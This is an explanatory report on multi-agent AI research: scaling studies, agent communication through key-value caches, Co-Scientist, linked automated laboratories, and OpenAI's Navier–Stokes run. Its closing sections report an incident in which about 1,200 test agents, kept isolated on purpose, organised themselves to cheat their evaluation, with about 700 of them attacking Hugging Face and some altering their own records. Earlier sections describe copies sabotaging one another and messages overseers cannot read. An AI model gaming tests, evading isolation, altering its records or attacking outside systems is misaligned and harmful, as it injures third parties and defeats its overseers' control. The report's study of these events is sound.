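The system scored 1.9 times as high but used 3.75 times as many tokens. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports Tran and Kiela's conclusion that the apparent advantage of such teams comes largely from extra computation, with some important exceptions. Epoch AI agrees that many of the gains come from using more tokens, but argues that a single agent could not have used so many well, because models struggle with very long contexts. If that is right, splitting the context between agents has a benefit as well as a drawback, and which is larger depends on how much there is to read.

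Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of using many agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. When agents worked separately on parts of the code assigned by the researchers, they found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. When 45 agents shared a forum and chose where to look, they found 266 with 27 million. About half of these were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents, and within those areas the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The agents on the forum built their own tools and specialised, but the experiment can't show how much of their success came from communication and how much from the freedom to search elsewhere.

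### Agents trained to work together

One reply to the disappointing results, made by Epoch AI in August 2025, is that researchers had given these agents written instructions to cooperate but had not trained them to do it. Anthropic's research system, for example, had fixed roles, and its instructions specified how many agents to start for different kinds of question. Users once improved models' answers by adding "let's think step by step" to their requests, until training made this unnecessary. Epoch AI expected training to make instructions for teamwork unnecessary too, and said that developers might announce models trained for it within a year or two.

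Several developers and research groups have now trained agents in this way. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) surveys the methods. The most common and cheapest method trains only the lead agent and leaves the others unchanged, as Moonshot AI did in the first stage of training the system behind Kimi K2.5. Training every agent together is harder because the reward is usually given to the whole team. If twenty agents produce a good report, the training process must determine whether a particular agent found the decisive evidence or slowed the others down. According to the survey, a simple form of joint training becomes unstable, and researchers have tried to fix this by calculating rewards separately for each agent.

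*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trained a small model to divide questions among other models and tools. After learning from examples, the system averaged 63.4 on tests mainly of mathematics, science and programming, and further training by reward raised this to 70.5. A majority vote among answers from the best single model scored 66.9, so the trained system scored less than four points higher than a method that needs almost no coordination.

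The same experiment suggests that a system made only of copies could be at a disadvantage. When the leader could call on just one kind of model, its average fell to 65.5. Kim and colleagues had found little benefit from mixing models, and centralised teams with mixed members did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams made up entirely of the strong model. The two results are compatible if variety helps only when the leader knows which member to use, which training can teach.

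*WideSeek-R1* (2026) trains the leader and its subagents together, using one shared model with separate contexts. The leader can learn to write clearer instructions, and the subagents can learn to follow them. However, the leader waits until every subagent has finished, so if nineteen finish in two minutes and one takes ten, the leader waits ten minutes. Training might help the leader divide the work more evenly, but even in a perfectly trained group, the work that has to be done in order would limit the speedup (Amdahl's law).

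### Communication without words

Hinton and Patel both expected digital minds to exchange more than text. Researchers have begun to build a limited version of this. As a model reads, it stores intermediate numbers in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to process the same text again. An agent can pass this cache to another copy of the same model, which can continue as if it had read the text itself.

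*Beyond tokens* (2026) reviews 18 methods that send internal numbers instead of text, half of which use these caches. Several papers report that communication became 2 to 24 times faster, although their measurement methods and hardware differed. The advantage grows with context length because the receiver avoids more reading. Most of the methods work only between copies of one model, so a single developer's fleet could use them much more easily than a mixed network. *KVMARK* (2026) reports that passing caches has consistently improved accuracy in mathematics, common-sense reasoning and programming, without extra training.

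A receiving agent may not need a complete cache, especially when it has already done work of its own. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, trained a small translator that sends a summary of only the information the receiver lacks. In early experiments with agents that had different contexts, this was 8.5 times faster than communicating in text, and the number of exactly correct answers rose by 23%.

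Kim and colleagues accept that such methods could change their results, since much of the overhead they measured came from turning reasoning into text and reading it again. The agents in Liu and colleagues' tests often received the right information but combined it wrongly, and a faster channel wouldn't obviously fix that. Overseers also can't read a cache, or any other message in internal numbers, and somebody could alter it on its way between agents. The method in *KVMARK* is designed to detect such changes.

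### What changes with better models

The models in the most critical experiments are no longer the strongest available. The most capable models Kim and colleagues tested were from 2025, and Liu and colleagues used only three models with publicly available weights. Anthropic has since compared several generations of its own models and found that some coordination failures have become much rarer.

In one test, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together pointed to the right one. With most models, groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, worse than chance. Groups of Claude Mythos 5, the best model in the test, chose correctly in about 85%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so dividing the facts made even the best group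 less accurate.

In another test, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of changes, but these often conflicted and few became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents managed to combine their work while sharing files. All the games were bad, however, so better coordination did not produce a better result.

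Anthropic also told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work, even though they had identical weights. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one copy locking out the others or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

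Cooperation may not improve automatically with intelligence. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* tested eight models in a setting where agents could help others at no loss to themselves and were explicitly told to do so. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative. Clear protocols roughly doubled the performance of agents that didn't know how to help, and small rewards for sharing worked for those that knew how but didn't. Both remedies are easy to apply, so this weakness may not last.

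Similar thinking may be harder to get rid of. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents that shared a limited computer system all tried to get their jobs through by sending requests as fast as possible. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds to vary more, but still to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

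These experiments measure what agents lose by working together, but none gave the same tasks to teams of people, who might lose more. Anthropic points out that human groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows and overlook what only one member knows. Four people could take the same test, and their score would be a much better standard for Mythos 5's 85% than the single agent's near-perfect score.

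## AI systems that draw on many sources and laboratories

In experiments such as SILO-BENCH, researchers divide a problem themselves, so they know the pieces fit together. A system that drew on many real laboratories would first have to work out which of their findings belonged together, if any did. Information scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1980s, using only published papers.

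### A treatment hidden in two sets of papers

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil in the diet might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. He did this without experiments, by connecting 25 articles showing that dietary fish oil causes certain changes in the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's. As far as he could tell, nobody had published the idea before.

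One group of researchers had connected fish oil (A) with the changes in the blood (B), and another had connected those changes with Raynaud's (C), so Swanson proposed a connection between A and C. Even if both links are true, this A-B-C inference produces only a hypothesis, because fish oil might change the blood too little to relieve Raynaud's, or might have another effect that cancels the benefit.

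People miss such links because they usually search by subject. A specialist who looks up Raynaud's finds the 34 articles and has no reason to look for the other 25. Following references wouldn't have helped, because citations didn't connect the two groups. Nobody can check every combination of subjects either. If medicine had 10,000 specialist subjects, they would form nearly 50 million pairs, and most pairs would contain nothing useful.

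Doctors at Albany Medical College then tested fish oil in a trial of 32 patients (*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, 1989). They randomly assigned patients to fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew who received which. Fish oil improved tolerance of cold in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease. Swanson's hypothesis was therefore at least partly right, though the trial was small.

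### Google's Co-Scientist

AI models can read far more papers than Swanson could. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents built on Google's Gemini models. A scientist gives the system a research goal in ordinary language. Some agents search the literature and propose hypotheses, and others criticise the hypotheses. A ranking agent compares them in a tournament and gives each an Elo rating, a score used in chess, which rises when a hypothesis wins. Other agents improve the leading hypotheses, and the tournament continues.

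The best-known test came from José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London. They study cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that are found in bacteria and spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium. A cf-PICI can make its own heads but not tails. Most phages infect only one species or strain, so it was puzzling that identical cf-PICIs appeared in many species.

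Penadés and Costa had found the explanation but not yet published it. The heads leave the cell without tails and then pick up loose tails from many different phages. The tail determines which bacteria a head can enter. Penadés says in Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* that his group had assumed for years that the particles were complete when they left the cell.

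The researchers gave Co-Scientist the question and some background, but none of their unpublished data. Two days later it had produced five ranked hypotheses. The top one was that the heads interact with the tails of different phages. Co-Scientist also suggested studying the two proteins that connect heads to tails, which the group already knew to be important. Other leading AI models didn't find the answer, according to Dolan (2025), in *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*.

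It is misleading to compare the system's two days with the researchers' ten years, as news reports did, because the researchers had spent much of that decade discovering the cf-PICIs, noticing the puzzle and proving their answer in the laboratory. Co-Scientist was given a well-framed question and did not prove its answer. Penadés also points out that its answer didn't explain how the heads acquire the tails, and that it lacked many of the new ideas in his paper.

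Much of the answer was also already in the literature. In 2023 Penadés's group had reported that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. Biologists had known for years that phages make more tails than they use, and that the tail determines the host. The proposal that the same heads could use tails from phages of different species was still new. Co-Scientist made much the same kind of inference as Swanson, which is less impressive than a discovery from nothing, but it is the ability a system would need to combine findings from many laboratories.

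Costa had first asked Co-Scientist how conjugation, another way for bacteria to pass on DNA, begins. Biologists had been unable to answer that question for 70 years. The system again offered five hypotheses, and the researchers realised that checking even the best one would take many months. Penadés then suggested trying a question whose answer they already had. If Co-Scientist can produce five plausible ideas in two days and a laboratory needs six months to test each, testing them one after another will take two and a half years.

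### Tests in the laboratory

Gary Peltz of Stanford asked Co-Scientist for ways to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, and it proposed three classes of drug. His team tested them on organoids, tiny models of the liver grown from human stem cells. Drugs from two of the classes reduced fibrosis, while a drug from the third was too toxic. Peltz had also chosen two targets himself because the literature supported them well, but drugs against those had no effect.

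Dolan reports that among more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, Peltz found seven that mentioned vorinostat, the most promising drug, and only two that had tested it directly against the disease. The idea was therefore already in the literature, but very few people had noticed it. The comparison with Peltz's own choices is too small to show that the system generally chooses better than experts. Peltz also told the system which mechanisms to consider and that he would be using organoids, so it benefited from his knowledge of what his laboratory could test.

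Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts selected some of them, and in lab tests these acted against leukaemia cells in a dish at doses patients could realistically receive. Many drugs that succeed at this stage later fail in people, so these results are much further from a treatment than the fish-oil trial was.

Evidence of the system's general quality is weaker than these cases might suggest. Co-Scientist rated its hypotheses in its own tournament. Across 203 research goals, their Elo ratings rose the longer it worked, and on 15 difficult problems they overtook the best guesses of biomedical experts. Experts also ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 of the problems, from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst. Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected from random rankings. It came first,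 but by a small margin and against models that are now well out of date.

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, has built a similar system called Robin, which Chemistry World's *Could AI research assistants speed up scientific discovery?* discusses alongside Google's. Robin also analyses experimental results and uses them to revise its hypotheses. In its best-known test, it proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People carried out the experiments, which used cells rather than patients. Robin uses results from only one laboratory at a time, along with information from papers.

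### Five laboratories and one planner

A chemistry project has come closer to learning from several laboratories at once. Felix Strieth-Kalthoff and Han Hao led a search for organic laser emitters, carbon-based molecules that can amplify light. Making and testing them requires equipment and skills that few laboratories have in one place. *Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop Discovery of Organic Laser Emitters* (2023), the first version of a paper that appeared in *Science* in 2024, describes how the researchers connected laboratories through the internet. The work went in a cycle:

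1. A planning program used all the results so far to choose which molecules to try next.
2. Robots in different laboratories made the molecules.
3. Instruments connected to the robots measured the molecules' optical properties.
4. The laboratories sent the results to a shared online system, and the planner used them to choose again.

Laboratories didn't have to wait for one another to finish a step. After the search, a team in Vancouver made larger amounts of the most promising material and sent it to Japan, where another team built and tested devices.

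The Acceleration Consortium (2024), the research network behind the project, reported that six teams in five laboratories found at least 21 top-performing candidate laser materials in two months. The University of Toronto counts only ten to 20 new candidates in the previous few decades. The 21 were promising materials, not finished lasers, and the two months cover only the final search. The project began in 2018, so the researchers presumably spent much longer preparing the chemistry, robots and software.

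The software sped up choosing molecules and passing on results, but the laboratories still had to make and measure each molecule, and the final samples had to travel to Japan. If each cycle took a day and a chemist would have needed an hour to choose the next molecule, a planner that chose instantly would save about 60 hours in two months, or 4% of the time. In work like this, a planner could save far more time by choosing better molecules, because the search would then need fewer cycles.

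Since then, developers have connected general AI models to automated laboratories. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed successive rounds of experiments on making a protein without living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested about 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of producing the protein fell by 40%. The project used a much more general model than the emitter search did, but only one company's laboratory. The task also suited automation unusually well, because robots can test thousands of small mixtures side by side and researchers can compare the results using a single number.

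### The Genesis Mission in late 2026

The largest attempt to connect laboratories is the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025. The US Department of Energy leads it and is supposed to combine the national laboratories' data and supercomputers with AI. The department aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, as Zhang (2026) explains in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, hopes to create an "Internet of Science".

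The department had unveiled the mission's computing platform and selected 297 projects by late November 2026. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that researchers had submitted more than 5,000 proposals. The largest recent awards went to 12 projects sharing $159 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. The department says the awards will advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but it uses the term for present-day AI.

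Most of the 12 projects concern a single problem, such as simulating a fusion device, extracting rare-earth elements or designing quantum magnets. Some could help to pool knowledge. The University of California San Diego plans to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, and other researchers could train models on it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will extend an AI assistant for particle accelerators to more sites. If the assistant can use what it learns at one accelerator to improve another, it will be learning across laboratories. The department announced the award only in October, so it is too early to expect results.

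Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of the participating laboratories, has used Google's AlphaEvolve, which generates and tests variations of computer code, to speed up scientific software on its Frontier supercomputer. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist at Oak Ridge, says in MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* that work that could have taken months or even years took days. His team had to define the goals carefully, and experts still have to review and test the code before anyone uses it. Software is among the easiest things to improve this way, because a computer can run each new version immediately.

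Money is the most obvious constraint. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support. But both houses of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee instead proposed about $468 million for Genesis-related work, and Congress hadn't agreed on a final figure. Gil said funding was limiting the mission's impact, and he also had to answer reports that his office was taking money from other research.

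### How close this comes to real-time learning

If an AI system learned from many laboratories in real time, a result in one could change the work at the others within hours, before anyone published it. Existing systems do only parts of this.

| System | What it learns from | When it can use a new result |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Published papers and what its users provide | After publication, unless a user provides it sooner |
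| Robin | Papers and experiments that people run for it | After each experiment in one project |
| Emitter planner | Measurements from the laboratories in the project | After each measurement |
| Genesis Mission | Different data in each project | It depends on the project |

The emitter planner came closest, but it could learn only about the properties of one family of molecules, so it couldn't have identified a failed emitter as a possible medical dye, for instance. Co-Scientist can connect distant subjects, but it can't use findings until they are published. If a laboratory takes a year to publish a finding, the system gets it a year late, however fast it reads.

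No technical barrier prevents a developer from combining the two by sending a general model measurements from many laboratories as they arrive. The model could keep the results in its notes even if its weights stayed frozen. Such a system would probably be most useful in chemistry and materials science, where robots can do much of the work and results come quickly. It would be harder to build in medicine, mainly for reasons other than the AI.

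### Obstacles to pooling results

Laboratories often have good reasons to keep results to themselves. University researchers may lose credit if they share a discovery early, and companies may lose a patent. The Imperial test was possible only because Penadés and Costa hadn't yet published their findings, so Co-Scientist couldn't have read them. Under the Genesis Mission, teams usually keep ownership of their inventions, while the government gets the right to use them. This encourages companies to take part but doesn't oblige them to share each day's results with competitors. The drug companies in MELLODDY also kept their data from one another.

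Other results stay in a laboratory because nobody thinks they are worth publishing. Suppose 20 laboratories test a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of getting a positive result by accident. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. If only that laboratory publishes, a system that reads every paper will find one success and no failures. With access to all 20 laboratories' records, the system would also find the failures, so pooling records in real time could make science more reliable as well as faster. The records would still omit tacit knowledge, which people use without writing it down, such as how a healthy cell culture looks to someone who has grown hundreds.

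Even results that laboratories are willing to share may not be comparable. If one laboratory measures a molecule's brightness in a liquid and another measures it in a thin film, the planner can't tell whether a difference comes from the molecule or the method. The emitter teams could avoid much of this problem because they designed their experiments together. A system that connected laboratories after their experiments were done would have to find out how each one made its measurements, and old records may not contain enough detail. The Genesis Mission has this problem on a much larger scale, because the national laboratories have collected data for many different purposes over decades.

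Pooling can also spread mistakes. In 2023 researchers at the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the results and argued that none of the materials was new. They could do so because the A-Lab's researchers had published their data and there was time to check it. If hundreds of laboratories had received the 41 results the same day and planned experiments around them, much of that work might have been wasted before anyone objected.

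Chains of inference make this worse. If the two links in an A-B-C argument are independent and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 64%. With four links, it falls to 41%. A system that treats its own conclusions as established facts will build longer and longer chains, and all its copies may rely on them equally. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) discusses a similar problem with systems such as Co-Scientist, that people may mistake a hypothesis worth testing for a discovery.

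Developers can reduce these risks by recording where each claim came from and how well it has been tested. In Co-Scientist, the agent that criticises hypotheses can search the literature, which helped to remove ideas that looked new but were implausible. Google is also testing AI tools for peer review with several scientific conferences, as its *Gemini for Science* describes. Such tools may catch many errors in reasoning or calculation, but they can't detect a wrong measurement if the paper gives no sign of the error. To find that kind of error, another laboratory has to repeat the experiment, preferably before others rely on the result.

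## Runs with hundreds or thousands of agents in 2026

AI agents working on mathematics can avoid most of these obstacles, because they need no laboratories and a computer can check each step of a proof written in a suitable language. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its agents had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Two months earlier, about 1,200 of the company's agents had organised themselves without permission, and more than half of them had attacked another company. Both groups were far larger than those in the controlled experiments, but neither run had a comparison group.

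### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force drives the fluid, which addresses two of the official versions of the problem. The versions without such a force remain open, and Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that these are the ones most people have in mind.

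Almost everything known about the run comes from OpenAI. The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down.

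OpenAI also gave its agents some "easier" problems, including one on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler problem for about 50 hours and found a breakdown. This led OpenAI's staff to move agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and give them the Euler solution. The staff encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this help, and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. If the Euler agents began at the same time as the others, the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes lasted less than 40 hours.

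People therefore did much of what research managers do. They chose the problems, kept the groups apart at first, recognised that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes more promising, and decided when to pool ideas. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. The arrangement resembles the semi-independent clusters that Singer and Garzino Demo favour, because each group had time to develop its own ideas before seeing anyone else's. The project is good evidence that thousands of copies can work productively on a hard problem when people direct them, but weak evidence that they could have managed it themselves.

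Other agents have worked with much less direction. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents a short description of a topic or field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make correct, useful progress and not stop. They supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. They describe much of the output as the incremental progress that makes up most of a scientist's work, so the results don't show that undirected agents could solve a prize problem.

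OpenAI says that the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output while solving Navier–Stokes. That is about 270 messages and 13 million tokens for each of 10,000 agents, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Unless the messages were very long, the agents spent only a small part of their output on communication. These figures don't include what the agents read. If each message reached ten other agents, the group had 27 million messages to read, and if each reached all 10,000, it had 27 billion. OpenAI's announcement doesn't state how many agents received each message or how the agents divided the work, so outsiders can't calculate how much work the coordination took.

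The financial cost is also uncertain. OpenAI's executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer paying list prices would have spent between several million and about ten million dollars. The same estimate includes a guess that OpenAI's own computing cost was nearer one million.

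### Whether the proof is correct

OpenAI released a 166-page written proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A model called GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version. The check establishes that the proof is valid for the statement as written in Lean, but people still have to confirm that this statement matches the problem the Clay Institute set.

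The first official reactions were favourable but cautious. The European Mathematical Society said on 10 September that the problem "may finally have been resolved", and the Clay Institute said the next day that it "has apparently been settled". The institute promised a deliberately unhurried evaluation. Its rules require a solution to appear first in an approved academic outlet, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize. Gusev and Bernal Neira reported in late September that independent review was still incomplete, and that the first two papers to study the construction had taken it as stated without checking the proof. A November paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), cites OpenAI's 166-page manuscript, but that doesn't mean the proof has been checked.

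In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raised a more specific objection in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, arguing that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also argue that no AI system can be relied on to translate mathematics into Lean without changing its meaning. They say this task is, in a precise sense, harder than deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop, which no general method can do.

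If they are right about this case, the Lean check gives no reason to trust the written proof. The theorem could still be true, because a valid Lean proof of the correct statement holds regardless of the accompanying paper. But mathematicians who want to know why the fluid breaks down will read the paper, and they would have to check its argument themselves.

### What the extra agents added

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, also made recent progress on these equations. They had collaborated privately for about a year with the help of Claude and Codex, building on a research programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In mid-August they found breakdowns in two related systems of fluid equations, including a version of the Euler equations with an outside force. They published their proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement.

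The rumour that prompted OpenAI's run turned out to be about their work. Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about the origin of the ideas. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Comparing 88 hours with 90 years would therefore be misleading. Two people with AI agents had come close to the same problem, although they had not published a solution to Navier–Stokes itself. They are also a more realistic rival for a fleet of agents than mathematicians working without AI.

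It is hard to tell how much the number of agents mattered. Naam objects that 10,000 is a count of the AI researchers OpenAI ran, and that somebody still has to measure what the additional ones contributed. Smaller groups have also produced striking results. The Euler solution took nearly 100 agents. In August Anthropic reported progress related to the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain points of a mathematical function all lie on one line. The best earlier result was a proof for about 42% of the points, and an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to more than 66%. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the model coordinated about sixty subagents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics.

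The Navier–Stokes run used about 4,200 times as many tokens. The problems differ, and one may have been much harder for AI than the other, so this doesn't mean that most of the tokens were wasted. OpenAI could run a proper test, similar to the one Trammell proposes, by giving the same Euler solution to groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, all running the same model, and recording how often and how quickly each group finds a proof.

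The results are less impressive for routine AI research. By Naam's reading of OpenAI's figures, the company's token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, so each experiment used about 78 times as many tokens. If tokens alone explained the increase in experiments, the exponent on Naam's scale would be only about 0.1.

That calculation may be too pessimistic. Agents also use tokens to read papers, write code and analyse results, which could make each experiment more valuable without increasing the number of experiments. OpenAI's supply of chips may also limit how many experiments it can run, regardless of the number of agents. In that case the agents have to wait for equipment, much like the copies that wait for infected monkeys to fall ill. Thousands of agents can search for a proof at once without this kind of wait, as long as there are enough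 computers to run them. This may explain much of the difference between the two cases, although OpenAI supplied the figures for both.

### An organisation nobody planned

OpenAI's staff decided how to organise the agents in the Navier–Stokes run, but in July 2026 other agents organised themselves. To test how well its models could attack software, the company launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Because of a fault in the test, many received tasks that could not be solved as intended and began to look for ways to cheat. Some found that they could leave messages for other agents. About 1,200 joined the resulting message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, hoping mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

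*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed independent account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which are records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI agreed the scope with them and could remove confidential information. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

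The investigators' data seems fairly complete. They could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in the transcripts. Their interpretation is less secure, because they had too much material to read and left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The investigators caught the AI analysts making mistakes and suspect they may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. About 7% of the transcripts also contain small false entries that agents made while testing ways to alter their own records.

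### Who did what

An agent started the board on the evening of 8 July because it needed help with an impossible task. Six hours after its first message, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages. The next morning another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing allowance. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the second agent became the board's main coordinator.

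This agent reasoned, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything." It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of their work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that began with this coordinator, which is compatible with a true share between about 17% and 48%. Even 17% would be considerable for an agent that could only ask, with no authority over the others.

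The group ran several large projects, each with dozens or hundreds of agents, and most of the projects explored different ways to cheat the test. Other agents maintained shared tools or monitored the computers the group was running on. A few looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing allowance and asked them to try experiments that could ruin those agents' chance of passing. Some agreed, and several lost their runs as a result, while the rest of the group learned from what happened.

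Wijk and colleagues say that the agents didn't seem to free-ride on one another's work. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal model, so this fits Sotala's expectation that copies would have less need to guard against selfish members. Other explanations are possible. One OpenAI researcher says the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and many of the volunteers thought they had already lost their chance of passing. Cooperation also took some persuasion. One agent promised to run a risky experiment and then tried to delay it, until another pressed it to keep its word because the result would "save hundreds".

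Excluding files, about 53% of the messages that the investigators could classify shared information or ideas, 27% were questions or requests, and only 5% were explicitly about coordination. These shares are approximate because the investigators sorted the messages automatically by their wording. The group therefore seems to have relied mainly on pooling what its members knew, with fairly little management.

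Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with a very long run. This is plausible, particularly for experiments that ended the run of the agent that tried them. But nobody has given a single agent the same total amount of computation. In controlled experiments, many teams looked less impressive when compared with a single agent on that basis.

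### Holds, vetoes and duplicated work

Agents that shared files and tools could easily spoil one another's work, so they developed rules. An agent could use HOLD to ask others to leave something alone or VETO to block a proposed action, and an "owner" was responsible for a file or project. The rules sometimes worked well. In one team, a file disappeared from shared storage while its owner was not responding. A second agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown during which others could veto, and restored the file when no one did. When the owner returned, it thanked the second agent for taking over.

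But nothing enforced these rules. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied. Another found that something had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. It suspected a reckless or malicious agent and decided to reverse the change and post a VETO.

Although the agents were near-identical copies, they also had to spend some effort establishing whom to trust, because anyone could post a message under any name. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action. Some agents then began to use digital signatures, which let a reader confirm that a message comes from the holder of a particular key. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. At least one recipient seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

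The agents also repeated one another's work. The main coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts". At least three agents seem to have solved one technical problem before the agent whose solution the others adopted, though the order is uncertain because the investigators had to reconstruct the times. That solution came with ready-to-use code and instructions, which may be why it spread.

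New ways of working spread more slowly than news. By the second day the board was becoming crowded, and an agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent independently had the same idea, and its first message from a colleague arrived roughly five hours after that. The earliest clear case the investigators found of one agent copying the idea from another came about eight hours after the second invention. An agent can use a new fact as soon as it reads it, but a mailbox is useless until other agents know about it and agree to use it, so faster communication shortens the delay but doesn't remove it.

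### A mistake they all shared

Within hours of starting the board, the agents found a way to cheat that would have worked, but they did not use it because they believed the test included a further check that would catch them. They had got the idea of this check from a paper about the test. Much of the group's work over the following days, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past the check, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not used it.

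This is a large-scale case of correlated errors. The agents had nearly identical weights and relied on the same paper, so hundreds more of them added almost no independent judgement about whether the check was real. A person at OpenAI could have told them in one sentence whether it was, but the agents had a reason not to ask.

The group was better at correcting errors when it could see the results. Some of the agents' computers restarted unexpectedly, and one agent claimed to have found a pattern and predicted when the next restarts would come. The prediction failed, and other agents quickly rejected the theory. Every affected agent could observe a restart and report it, but an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not tell the others whether it had passed.

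### Joining and refusing the attack

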